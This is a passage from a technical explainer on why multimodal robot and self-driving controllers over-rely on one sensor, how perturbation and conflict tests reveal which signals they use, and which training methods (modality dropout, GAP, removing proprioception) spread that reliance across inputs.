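Lu and colleagues attribute this to how the two inputs share the training error. Their controller processes images and proprioception in separate branches, then combines the results to choose an action. The update to the vision branch is a product of three factors: the error in the predicted action, the effect of the visual features on that action, and the effect of the branch's weights on the features. When a gripper closes, only a few pixels change in the image, but a number in the proprioceptive input switches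 from its open value to its closed value. Training can therefore reduce the error fastest through proprioception. Once the error is small, the updates to the vision branch are small too, as they were for the yards sensor.

The algebra gives an exact result for the tank, but only a plausible account of a deep network, because the network's branches keep changing as they learn. Lu and colleagues therefore looked for direct evidence in a simulated task in which a robot picks up a part and fits it onto a base. They let the camera-only controller run the robot, except for ten time steps in which they used the actions that the combined controller chose from the same observations. Then they counted how often the robot still completed the task.

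The swap made little difference while the arm was moving steadily, but it noticeably reduced success when the robot was locating the base or fitting the part. At those moments the robot has to find an object, which it can't do from its joint angles. The result supports the idea that the combined controller used vision too little when vision mattered most. However, it comes from one task, and a controller could also choose worse actions at difficult moments for other reasons.

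In a further test, the researchers froze the vision branch from the combined controller and trained a new final stage to choose actions from its output alone. This version completed the assembly task 61 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for a controller trained with cameras alone. The comparison isn't exact, because the camera-only controller could adjust all its parts during training, but it suggests that the combined controller's vision branch had learned less. When Lu and colleagues weakened the updates to proprioception during parts of training, the frozen branch's score rose to 74 percent.

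Whether relying on one input does harm also depends on what changes when the controller is in use. When the researchers moved the objects to unfamiliar positions in the assembly task, the combined controller succeeded 62 percent of the time and the camera-only controller 78 percent. The two did about equally well when the researchers changed the color of the objects or the lighting, since neither change affects the joint sensors.

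Causal confusion may add to the problem. In a demonstration, the expert sees the object and moves the arm toward it, so the arm's position reflects where the object is. A controller can then predict the next movement from the arm's position without using the image. Once the controller moves the arm itself, the arm's position is a reliable guide to the object's location only if the controller's earlier movements were accurate.

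### Predictive or easy to use

Research on image recognition offers a more general explanation of why a controller can come to rely on a few joint readings instead of a camera. A network takes a *shortcut* when it relies on a feature that works on the training data but fails elsewhere, as when it recognizes a bird by its background. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of such a feature. Its *predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the right answer, and its *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

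Researchers trained neural networks on artificial data with two features. One feature gave the right answer 90 percent of the time, and the other was usually less reliable but much larger in scale. They compared each network with the best possible classifier for the same data, which accounts for how reliable each feature is. Networks with nonlinear layers, which nearly all modern networks have, relied more on the larger feature than this classifier did, and deeper networks did so even more. When the difference in scale was large enough, they preferred the larger feature even though it was less reliable.

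When each picture contained a colored circle and a colored square, a standard image network also favored the shape that covered more pixels, even when its color was less predictive. In a set of bird pictures, removing parts of the background made networks better at identifying birds shown against misleading backgrounds. By this account, joint angles have high availability because they reach the controller as a few ready-made numbers, while information about an object's position is spread over thousands of pixels.

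Hermann and colleagues also found that linear networks, which only multiply and add, have little or no such bias. Their theoretical measure of bias is whether rescaling a feature changes the pattern of the network's outputs, apart from their overall size, and in a linear network it doesn't. A linear network can still depend mostly on one input. The tank controller is linear and depends on one sensor for 90 percent of its output, and their formula for a linear network gives the same 90/10 split for two equally predictive features with scales of 3 and 1.

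In their experiments, the two features also varied separately, so one particular weighting fitted the data best. The tank's sensors always show the same level, so every weighting with 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits equally well. Suppose the recordings also included times when the feet sensor was stuck at zero and an expert set the valve correctly using the other sensor. Only w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 would then fit all the data. Gradient descent would eventually reach those weights, and the difference in scale would affect only how long it took.

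Predictivity and availability are harder to separate outside artificial data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied how closely a shortcut matched the correct label and found that a closer match made the shortcut more available. A feature that nearly always gives the right answer in training may therefore be more available as well as more predictive.

### Which input comes to dominate?

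Two 2022 papers described how a network that learns from several inputs can come to depend on one. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* proposed that a network relies mainly on the modality it learns from fastest. *Modality Competition* proved that, in a particular type of network, random differences in the starting weights can give one modality an early advantage, and that the units that respond to it then specialize in it and ignore the other.

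Later theory shows that the input a network learns to use first need not be the more useful one. According to *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025), a network with two sensors and weights that start near zero first learns to use one sensor alone. Which one depends on the statistics of the data, and in the paper's small example it was the sensor that reduced the error less. The network can learn to use the other sensor later, but by then it may have fitted the first one too closely.

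*Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) examines training each input separately before combining them. Depending on how far each input's training has progressed, joint training can strengthen the original imbalance, preserve it, reverse it or remove it. The paper derives these outcomes for a simplified network and notes that the quantity that determines the outcome cannot be calculated exactly for a real deep network. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) analyzes a case with text and images that closely resembles the tank. The text carries a clearer signal, so it removes most of the error early, and the updates to the image branch fade even though that branch could still improve.

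In some robots, vision dominates. *Learning When to See and When to Feel* (2026) describes controllers that combine camera images with force measurements. Force readings are noisy and matter only during brief contact, while images are detailed and always available. Simply combining the two can produce a controller that relies on the images and ignores the force readings, even when those readings contain information the images lack. A general rule that robots rely too much on joint readings would therefore mislead a developer whose robot has to push a plug into a socket.

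Relying on some inputs more than others is not necessarily a fault. *PDMP* (2026) argues that the modality that dominates training is sometimes not the one that performs best alone, and that letting the best performer dominate gives better results than forcing a balance. These results measure accuracy with every input working, so they don't show what happens when a sensor sticks and gives wrong readings. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) points out that developers typically assume all inputs will be available and let training determine how far the controller relies on each. Two robots with the same sensors can therefore fail in different ways when one sensor goes wrong, and a list of their inputs won't show which robot has learned to manage without it.

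## How can one tell which signals a controller uses?

The surest way to tell whether a controller uses a signal is to change the signal and see whether the controller acts differently. Developers can remove a signal, freeze it, shift it by a fixed amount or make it contradict another. The choice of test matters because a controller that copes well with a missing signal may still follow a wrong one.

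### Why recordings can't settle it

No number of recordings made with working sensors can show which signals a controller uses, because the signals agree in all of them. The tank's drain controller, which has one sensor that reads in feet and one that reads in yards, would make no errors on these recordings whether it used one sensor or both.

A model can score well without the signal it is supposed to use. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), GPT-4o scored 75.75 on questions about driving scenes when it was given clear images and 73.21 when it was given none. With images that imitated a camera crash, it scored 84.08. GPT-4o probably got most of its answers from the wording of the questions or from general knowledge about driving.

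Driving in a simulator is a harder test because the controller's actions affect the situations it faces next. But the test software can also supply a signal that hides a weakness. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes this problem in Bench2Drive, a widely used simulator benchmark. The benchmark's default controller can replace a model's steering with an angle toward the next target point on the route, so a car may stay on course even if the model made poor use of its cameras.

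### Which faults should a test imitate?

In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) sort faults in cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) by cause, which can be damaged hardware, the environment, poor calibration, faulty software inside the sensor, or a combination of these. Faults can also be permanent, intermittent or brief. Their software can add 94 such faults to recorded data, each at four levels of severity.

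Some of these faults are much easier to notice than others. A dead lidar returns no points, which even a simple program can detect. A camera knocked slightly out of alignment still produces sharp, normal-looking pictures, but with everything in the wrong place. The left vane on Lion Air flight 610 had a similar fault and read too high. A test that only disconnects sensors would miss faults like these.

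### Removing, freezing and shifting a signal

After training, the tank's drain controller computed

setting = 0.3 × feet reading + 0.1 × yards reading.

The table shows what happens when one sensor fails and the other keeps working.

| Fault | Correct setting | Fault in the feet sensor | Fault in the yards sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading drops to zero with the water 1 yard too high | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
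| Reading freezes at 1 yard while the water rises to 2 yards | 2 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Reading is 1 yard too high with the water 1 yard too high | 1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

All three tests expose the dependence on the feet sensor because this controller has no protection against faults. Another controller might normally use the feet sensor but switch to the yards sensor if the two differ by more than 2 yards. With the water 3 yards too high, a dead feet sensor triggers the switch, and the controller passes the test. A feet sensor that reads 1 yard too high never triggers the switch, so the valve stays open too far. A frozen sensor causes no error at first, so a short test may end before the water has moved far enough to reveal one.

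Removing a signal is also complicated because the developer has to put something in its place. In the tank, zero means that the water is at its target level, so replacing a reading with zero tests a plausible wrong signal rather than a missing one. A black camera image, by contrast, may look like nothing in the training data, and a controller may react badly to it even if it normally makes little use of the camera. Lee avoided both problems with the forest drone by replacing each input with the same input from another moment.

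### Driving systems with a failed sensor

*Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares programs that combine cameras and lidar to find cars, pedestrians and other objects in recorded street scenes. The scores below are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a program finds more objects in the right places with fewer false detections. Park and colleagues designed MoME, and BEVFusion is one of two programs with that name.

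| Program | Both sensors | No lidar | Lidar covers only the front third | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 67.9 | 0.0 | 21.1 | 56.2 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 43.9 | 61.7 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 42.5 | 50.6 | 63.6 |

With both sensors working, BEVFusion scores within about 3 points of the others. Without lidar it detects nothing, even though its cameras still work. A program called DETR3D scored 34.9 using only cameras, so cameras alone provide enough information for a better result. Losing the cameras lowered BEVFusion's score by almost 12 points, so it does use them, but it seems to have learned to use them only in combination with lidar. CMT and MoME were trained with modality dropout, a method that hides whole sensors at random. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes another program trained this way, which kept 85 percent of its normal precision without cameras and 67 percent without lidar.

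Possenti and colleagues point out that radar faults have received less study. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) covers five designs that combine radar with cameras. Even moderate disturbances to the camera images severely degraded performance, while disturbances to the radar had less effect. The paper attributes the difference largely to designs that depend mainly on the camera. A small effect from a radar fault is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because it may only mean that the system hardly uses its radar.

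These programs only find objects, but driving also requires choosing how to respond to them. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) uses recordings to test a program that plans a car's path.

| Images available | Average distance from the recorded path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| All cameras | 0.59 m | 0.09% |
| Front camera only | 0.68 m | 0.22% |
| Blank images | 2.76 m | 1.83% |

With only the front camera, the average error rose by about 15 percent, but the collision rate more than doubled. The side and rear cameras may matter only in a few situations, which have little effect on an average over ordinary driving.

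### Making two signals contradict each other

In a conflict test, researchers give a controller two signals that call for different actions and record which one it follows. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *ReViP* on a real robot arm that had to pick up a cup and put it in a box. Its controller was π0, a robot foundation model that receives camera images, a written instruction and the robot's proprioception. The researchers closed the gripper early, near the cup but not around it. The proprioceptive readings then resembled those after a successful grasp, while the camera images showed that the gripper had missed.

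The robot carried on toward the goal without the cup in 46 of 50 trials and went back for it in the other 4. When the researchers hid the robot's state by replacing it with zeros, it carried on in 17 of 50 trials and went back in 33. With no interference, hiding the state lowered the success rate from 70 to 40 percent.

The drop from 46 to 17 almost certainly means that proprioception caused most of these errors. It can't have been the only cause, because the robot still carried on in a third of the trials without it. The success rate may have fallen because the robot needs its joint readings to move accurately, or because the zeros disrupted a controller designed for real readings. In LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks, hiding the state lowered success only from 94.2 to 90.5 percent, so the result from one robot and one cup is weak evidence of how much success would fall elsewhere.

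Li and colleagues also built a benchmark of eight simulated tasks in which the instruction stays the same but the scene changes. In five tasks, the robot drops the object it is carrying, such as a block of butter or a carton of orange juice. In two, the target and a similar-looking object trade places. In the last, both the target and its destination are somewhere new. A robot that repeats the movements from its demonstrations will fail all eight tasks.

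Scores on the standard tasks were a poor guide to scores on this benchmark. UniVLA succeeded in 95.2 percent of standard attempts, π0 in 94.2 percent and π0-Fast, a variant of π0, in 85.5 percent. The order reversed on the benchmark, where UniVLA scored 18 percent, π0 36 percent and π0-Fast 44 percent.

The dropped objects create a less clear conflict between signals than the cup does. The simulator causes each drop by forcing the gripper open, which the robot's own measurements may register. The benchmark also counts only completed tasks, so a robot that notices the drop but fails its second grasp gets the same score as one that never notices.

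Driving tests can create a conflict between sensors too. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) contains 100 pairs of short simulated routes, and the two routes in each pair are identical except for one change. In the most extreme case, a wall blocks the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. A camera may mistake the photograph for open road, but lidar measures the distance to a solid surface. TransFuser++, which has both sensors, drove into the wall anyway. So did the three other models that the researchers examined closely, and scores fell from around 100 on the unblocked routes to 0.

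TransFuser++ also hit large, unfamiliar obstacles that were plainly visible in its lidar data. It may have been using the lidar but responding only to shapes it knew from training. Removing the main warning sign from a construction site lowered its score from 33 to 0. The score of PlanT 2.0, which receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, fell from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones but left the sign. Disconnecting one sensor at a time would not reveal this problem, because the controller depends on one pattern within a signal.

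### Which part of a signal matters?

An experimenter can find such a pattern by changing one part of a signal and keeping the rest the same. Jung and Park (2026) did this in *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* with a simulated humanoid robot that had to pick up an apple on its left or right and put it on a plate. They started the robot from 17 poses, and from one of them it usually reached with its right hand even when the apple was on its left.

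The researchers compared this pose with a similar one that did not produce the habit. The poses differed most in two joints of the right arm, so the researchers swapped the values of those joints between the poses. As a control, they swapped the values of two other joints. The table shows how often the robot used its right hand.

| Starting pose | Unchanged | Two key joints exchanged | Two other joints exchanged |
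|---|---|---|---|
| With the habit | 7 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 9 of 9 |
| Without the habit | 0 of 12 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 12 |

Four trials are very few, but the exchange switched the habit off in one pose and on in the other, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The control, in which the other joints were exchanged, is weaker than it looks. Those joints differed less than a third as much between the two poses, so exchanging them was a smaller disturbance.

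The experiment shows that the arm's position determined which hand the robot used, but not whether the controller got that position from the joint readings or from the cameras, which can also capture the arm. Hiding the right wrist camera lowered the rate of wrong-hand attempts from 97 to 41 percent, while hiding the left one lowered it only to 88 percent. Jung and Park treat these figures as a measure of sensitivity. They don't use them to estimate how much of the behavior each input caused, because a hidden camera may be an unfamiliar input.

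The original training data help explain why pose mattered. The demonstrations started from one pose when the apple was on the left and another when it was on the right, so the pose alone was enough to determine the correct hand. New demonstrations used eight poses, each with the apple on both sides. With this training, average success across six test poses rose from 14 to 73 percent for a controller with wrist cameras. The controller in the joint experiment also had this training but still had the habit in one pose.

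### Measuring how much the output changes

Success and failure are coarse measures, so developers often measure the change in a controller's output directly. The result depends on how they define the output. The humanoid's controller outputs target positions for its joints, usually close to their current positions. Suppose a joint is at 50 degrees and the controller sends it to 52 with a camera and to 51 without. Removing the camera changes the target by only about 2 percent but halves the movement. When Jung and Park hid the wrist cameras, the change was likewise much larger in the commanded movements than in the target positions.

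A disturbance that greatly changes a system's output on recorded data doesn't necessarily cause trouble on the road. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) applied 72 kinds of disturbance to recorded camera images and lidar data. They then took the disturbances that ran fast enough and added them to the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat while it drove itself along a city street at 20 kilometers an hour. One system steered using a camera, and a separate one drove using lidar.

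For the camera system, the change in steering on recordings had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the failure rate on the road, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For lidar, the share of objects that the system lost on recordings correlated with failures at 0.40. None of the five cases that changed steering most on recordings were among the five worst on the road. Simulated raindrops changed the steering eight times as much as a filter that left only fine detail. When each was applied at full strength, the car finished the route with the raindrops but had a collision when the filter was used.

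Recordings leave out the feedback that lets small steering errors accumulate on the road. The test used one street and two single-sensor systems, so the correlations may differ on other streets or in other systems.

### Gradients and attention weights

Developers can also examine a controller without disturbing its inputs by computing gradients. A *gradient* is the rate at which the output changes with a very small change in one input. In the tank example, the feet sensor supplies nine times as much of the output as the yards sensor, but its gradient is only three times as large (0.3 versus 0.1). Gradients also depend on the units. If the feet sensor reported in inches and the valve behaved as before, that sensor's gradient would be 0.3 ÷ 12 = 0.025, and the yards sensor would appear to matter more.

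Multiplying each gradient by the sensor's usual range solves the problem of units, but a gradient still describes only the effect of very small changes. A simple tank controller runs the pump until the gauge reads 6 meters. At 5 meters the gradient is zero because a slightly different reading would not stop the pump, even though the gauge alone controls it. A steep gradient can also mislead. If a car's braking is very sensitive to a tire-pressure reading that stays constant for the whole trip, that reading can't explain why the car braked at one moment and not another.

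*Attention weights* come from a common type of neural network that combines information from its inputs as a weighted sum:

result = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

An attention layer multiplies the information from each input, v, by an attention weight, a, and the weights add up to 1. A large weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution. If a₁ = 0.9 and v₁ = 0.1, the first input contributes 0.09, while a second input with a₂ = 0.1 and v₂ = 5 contributes 0.5. Later stages of the network can also discard what an earlier stage attended to. Earlier stages may already have mixed the inputs, so that a weight on "the camera" also applies to information from other sensors.

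*PriorEye* (2026) gives an example of how developers interpret attention weights. The system plans a car's path using its own cameras and stored images of the location. In one scene, the researchers made it fetch images from about 500 meters away. Its attention moved entirely from those images to a persistent memory, with a weight of 1.00, and the planned path hardly changed. The researchers concluded that the system had in effect discarded the bad images. The path is better evidence for this than the weight, because it shows how changing the input affected the plan. But the path would also have hardly changed if the stored images had never mattered in that scene.

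### Hazards that a model leaves out

A model can also detect a signal and fail to mention it. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested for this by keeping the input fixed and changing the instruction. Shin wrote 64 short radiology scenarios, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated danger, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked for all significant findings, four language models reported the danger almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they reported it much less often:

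| Model | Danger reported |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% |

Inability can't explain the omissions, because the same model reported the same danger under the broader instruction. Obedience to the instruction is a convincing explanation for another version of the test, where the models were forbidden to mention anything except the nodule and none reported the danger. It is less convincing for the detailed work-up, since that instruction didn't forbid a warning. Shin also argues that people miss things for the same reason, as when radiologists searching for nodules overlooked a picture of a gorilla on a scan.

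The results varied more between models than with model size. Claude Opus 4.8 reported the danger in at least 83 percent of cases under either narrow instruction, while GPT-5 never did in the cases where it gave a usable answer. The effect was weaker in 36 written driving scenarios with more conspicuous hazards. Two of the tested models also scored the answers, though their scores agreed closely.

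Shin pasted a yellow star onto chest pictures. GPT-4o never mentioned the star when asked to count ribs, but reported it in nearly every picture when asked to describe everything. Some of those reports may have been guesses, because when asked to describe everything, it also reported an artificial object in 36 percent of pictures without one.

Shin then gave each narrow report, along with the original scenario, to a second model and asked it to look for omissions. The first model had missed the danger in all 24 scenarios, and the second caught it every time. The second model also raised false alerts in 3 of 24 scenarios that contained no such danger. A hospital that screens thousands of scans would need staff to review such alerts.

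## Which training methods keep several signals in use?

The simplest method is to hide whole inputs at random during training, so that the controller learns to manage without each of them. Developers can also hide whichever input the controller depends on most, slow down learning from that input or remove it for good. If an input is misleading, they can run experiments to find out what the expert was responding to. All of these methods have raised success rates in tests, but they can reduce precision or require careful tuning, extra cameras or an expert's time. They also prepare a controller much better for a signal that disappears than for one that is wrong.

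### Hiding whole sensors

Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017), in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, developed an early form of modality dropout for a simulated racing car. The car learned to drive through reinforcement learning, using a laser scanner, a front camera and a set of ten numbers describing its speed, position and moving parts. During training, the program repeatedly picked one of the seven combinations that leave at least one source on. With all seven equally likely, each source was missing three times out of seven.

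The program also multiplied the remaining values by the total number of input values divided by the number still present, so that the later layers of the network received a signal of about the usual strength. The network therefore behaved differently depending on which sensors were missing.

When the researchers blocked sensors at random, an ordinary controller with all three sources drove poorly. Its camera supplied 88 percent of its input values, and its performance dropped sharply without the camera. A controller trained with whole-sensor dropout could keep driving with both the camera and the laser blocked. With every sensor working, its final training score was slightly lower than the ordinary controller's.

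In the paper, random noise in the sensors lowered the dropout controller's score by 9.8 percent and a comparison system's score by 51.7 percent. The comparison system consisted of three single-sensor controllers and a program that chose between them, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of dropout.

A car can also choose different actions depending on which sensors it uses, so it could jerk when one cuts out. Liu and colleagues therefore added a penalty for choosing different actions from different combinations of sensors. With one of their two learning algorithms, dropout alone reduced the variance in steering between combinations from 0.118 to 0.082, and adding the penalty reduced it to 0.014. With the other, dropout alone reduced it from 0.333 to 0.030, and adding the penalty made almost no further difference.

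### What hiding does to the tank

After ordinary training, 90 percent of the tank's drain controller's output came from the feet sensor and 10 percent from the yards sensor. Suppose a developer now replaces each sensor's reading with zero in 20 percent of the training cases, but never both readings in the same case.

Let a be the fraction of the correct valve setting that the feet sensor supplies, and b the fraction that the yards sensor supplies. The output should be 1 in every case. It is a + b when both sensors are present, which happens 60 percent of the time, and a or b when only one is. Training therefore minimizes

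0.6(a + b − 1)² + 0.2(a − 1)² + 0.2(b − 1)².

At the minimum, the slope for each fraction is zero:

0.6(a + b − 1) + 0.2(a − 1) = 0

0.6(a + b − 1) + 0.2(b − 1) = 0.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives a = b. Putting b = a into the first gives 1.4a = 0.8, so a = 4/7, or about 57 percent.

If the feet sensor drops to zero, the valve now opens to 57 percent of the correct setting instead of 10 percent. The difference in units no longer determines the outcome, because only one pair of weights gives the smallest error. But if the yards sensor drops to zero, the valve now opens to 57 percent instead of 90 percent. When both sensors work, the output is 8/7 of the correct setting, or about 14 percent too high. This error is present every day, whereas sensor failures are rare.

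Hiding the sensors more often makes the bargain more extreme:

| Each sensor hidden in | Output with one sensor missing | Output with both present |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of cases | 53% | 106% |
| 20% of cases | 57% | 114% |
| 40% of cases | 75% | 150% |

No fixed weights are right in every case, because a, b and a + b can't all equal 1. Liu and colleagues' rule would avoid this problem by doubling the remaining reading when one of the two sensors is off. Then a = b = ½ is exactly right whether one or both sensors are on. In use, though, the controller needs some indication that a sensor is off.

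A controller with many sensors may encounter few of the possible combinations of available sensors during training. Three sensors have seven combinations with at least one available, but ten have 1,023. *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning* (2026) argues that existing methods for handling missing inputs are limited because they need retraining for a new pattern of loss. It also notes that even robot controllers designed for robustness recover little after a complete camera failure.

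### Hiding the dominant input

Random hiding treats every input alike, including those the controller already neglects. Shikada and colleagues instead hide the input that the controller currently depends on most. They describe the method in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* and tested it on a two-armed robot. The robot received images from three cameras, a written instruction and the electric currents in its motors, which reflect contact with objects. Each training step goes as follows:

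1. Take the input that had the largest share of attention at the previous step, and blank it in a random fraction of the training examples.
2. Run the controller and average its attention weights to estimate each input's current share, p.
3. Compute the balance of the shares, H = −Σ p log p, and subtract a small multiple of it from the training error before updating the controller.
4. Record which input now has the largest share, for use in the next step.

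The entropy H is about 1.10 when three inputs get equal shares of attention and about 0.23 when the shares are 95, 3 and 2 percent, so subtracting H from the loss rewards balanced attention. The blanked fraction rises from zero to 60 percent by a fifth of the way through training and returns to zero over the last fifth.

To imitate brief camera loss, the researchers blanked all three cameras with a 10 percent probability for each new batch of planned movements. They ran five trials of each task under each condition.

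| Task | Ordinary, all inputs | Ordinary, camera loss | Targeted, all inputs | Targeted, camera loss | Random, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand a bottle up | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Close a zipper | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a zipper | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fold a towel | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Throw away trash | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pull out a plug | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Total of 30 | 14 | 2 | 15 | 15 | 4 |

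The gap between 2 and 15 successes is too large to attribute to luck, but the results for single tasks are less reliable. For example, the targeted version went from 3 successes to 5 at pulling out a plug after camera loss, which shouldn't make that task easier. Its performance on two tasks got worse with every input present, which may reveal a real drawback. It never grasped the zipper's pull tab, and in its failed attempts at the towel it caught only one end. Both tasks need precise vision, and a controller trained to depend less on its cameras might well lose precision, although five trials can't establish that.

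Random dropout did so badly with every input present that the researchers didn't test it with camera loss. That result is a poor guide to random dropout in general. This version blanked each input in up to 20 percent of examples, the same rate as in the tank, but it lacked the reward for balanced attention, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of choosing which input to hide. The reward may matter more. Before any hiding began, it had already brought the shares of attention to 29 percent for language, 37 for vision and 34 for the motor currents, and they were the same at the end of training. The experiment didn't include a version with the reward and no hiding, which would have helped test this.

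The robot's movements are better evidence than its attention weights. When a batch of movements planned without vision arrived, the ordinary controller's commands jumped on average 3.1 times as much as usual, compared with 2.3 times for the targeted version. The cameras came back within moments, and a camera that stays dark for the whole task would be a much harder test.

### Slowing down the easier input

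Gradient Adjustment with Phase-guidance (GAP), developed by Lu and colleagues, changes how fast the controller learns from its inputs without altering the inputs themselves. It slows learning from proprioception most when the motion changes and the robot needs its cameras.

GAP divides each demonstration into stretches of steady motion. A small network then estimates ρ, the probability that a given moment belongs to a transition between them. The part of the controller that processes proprioception updates its weights by the rule

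new weights = old weights − λ(1 − ρ) × η × gradient,

where η is the normal learning rate and λ is a constant, set to 0.3. The part that processes images learns at the normal rate. By this formula, the proprioceptive part learns at 30 percent of normal speed during steady motion (ρ = 0) and at 3 percent of normal speed in a likely transition (ρ = 0.9).

The same method works on the tank, where the learning rates determine each sensor's share of the output. Reducing the learning rate for the feet sensor's weight to 30 percent of normal lowers that sensor's share from 90 to 73 percent. At a ninth of the normal rate, the two sensors contribute equally.

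In Lu and colleagues' tests, GAP turned proprioception from a handicap into an advantage:

| Controller | Average success, eight simulated tasks | Successes in 120 attempts, real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 73% | 76 |
| Cameras and proprioception, ordinary training | 63% | 52 |
| Same, with proprioception hidden at random | 73% | 70 |
| Same, with GAP | 81% | 99 |

GAP still helped when objects were in unfamiliar places. In the assembly task, it succeeded there 88 percent of the time, 10 percentage points more than the camera-only controller. It also raised the average success rate of Octo, a robot foundation model, from 73 to 90 percent across four tasks. Random hiding did better than GAP, 79 percent to 74, on one simulated task where the robot had to push an object to a point hidden from its camera by a wall.

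GAP needs careful tuning. Lu and colleagues used it for the first 50 of 100 passes through the training data. When they kept it on for 90, success on the assembly task dropped from 94 to 72 percent, slightly below ordinary training. Their description also leaves the exact rule unclear. In the printed formula, a smaller λ slows learning from proprioception more, but they report that too small a λ slows it too little. The printed procedure also averages ρ over each batch of examples, which would blur the distinction between transitions and steady motion that the method depends on. A developer would have to resolve both problems before implementing GAP.

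### Removing an input altogether

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, remove proprioception and train the robot on images alone. They call the result a State-free Policy. In their main example, the foundation model π0 was trained on demonstrations of putting a pen into a holder on a table 80 centimeters high. Every version below succeeded in all 30 trials at that height. The researchers then changed the table's height.

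| Version | Table at 72 cm | Table at 90 cm |
|---|---|---|
| With proprioception | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| With proprioception, reading shifted to match the table | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| With proprioception, random height errors added in training | 24 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Without proprioception, normal wrist camera | 30 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Without proprioception, two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

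The second row is the best evidence about the cause. Shifting one reading by the change in table height restored every success, so the controller must have learned to act at a particular height above the floor. The reading was correct throughout. Removing proprioception raised average success on the real-robot tasks from 0 to 85 percent at new heights and from 6 to 64 percent when the researchers moved things sideways. Recording more demonstrations was a poor substitute. A controller that used proprioception and was trained at ten table heights from 75 to 84 centimeters still succeeded only 12 percent of the time at 72 and 90 centimeters.

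The method works only if the controller outputs gripper movements relative to the gripper's current position. When it output absolute positions or joint angles, it never succeeded at new heights. The cameras must also show everything the task requires, and the robot may need further training if someone moves it somewhere with a different background. In two-armed robots, the idle arm sometimes moved unexpectedly.

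Removing the overhead camera as well raised success from zero to 100 percent with the table at 100 centimeters. Both removals helped the robot cope with a new layout but left it with fewer signals to fall back on. Without the overhead camera, the State-free robot has replaced its overdependence on its joints with total dependence on its wrist cameras.

Whether proprioception is worth keeping also depends on how the controller receives it. In *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of feeding it into π0.5, a later version of π0, in simulated kitchens. Across 45 simple tasks, the controller succeeded 54.6 percent of the time without proprioception and between 55.7 and 57.7 percent with it, depending on the method. Only the best method, writing the readings as text in the instruction, was clearly better than omitting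 them, and even its gain had a 95 percent interval of 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points.

Larger differences appeared in 20 tasks that chained several steps together. Without proprioception, the success rate was 28.4 percent.

| Where the readings enter | Current reading only | Last eight readings |
|---|---|---|
| With the images and the instruction | 34.4% | 33.8% |
| In the part that generates actions | 28.2% | 39.0% |

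To check that the history was responsible for the best result, the researchers filled all eight places with copies of the current reading. Success fell from 39.0 to 30.8 percent. Lengthening the history to as many as 96 readings eventually made performance worse on the simple tasks, especially those with knobs and switches. The copycat problem would be expected to cause a decline like this, but the experiment didn't test for copying. Most of the figures come from a single training run in simulation.

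These gains are consistent with the results with the pen, because the kitchen tests resembled the training data. Zhao, Lu and colleagues found little difference under familiar conditions, with 93.8 percent success in one set of simulated tasks with proprioception and 94.5 percent without. Joint readings seem to help modestly when positions mean what they did in training, and to hurt when someone changes the table. A developer whose robot will always work at one workbench therefore has much less reason to remove them.

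### Finding what the expert responded to

Making a controller depend on several inputs is the wrong remedy if one of them is misleading. A car trained with dropout would learn to brake for pedestrians when the dashboard is hidden, but it could still wait for the brake light when the dashboard is visible. The developer needs to know which input the expert was responding to.

de Haan and colleagues begin with something very like dropout. They train one controller on random subsets of its inputs and tell it which ones are hidden, so that it learns a separate way of acting for every subset. They then look for the subset that contains only the true causes, in one of two ways:

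- *Expert queries.* The program collects situations and picks those where the subsets disagree most about what to do. It asks the expert what they would do there and favors the subsets that agree with the answers.
- *Trial runs.* The program lets the controller act with different inputs hidden and favors the subsets that earn the most reward.

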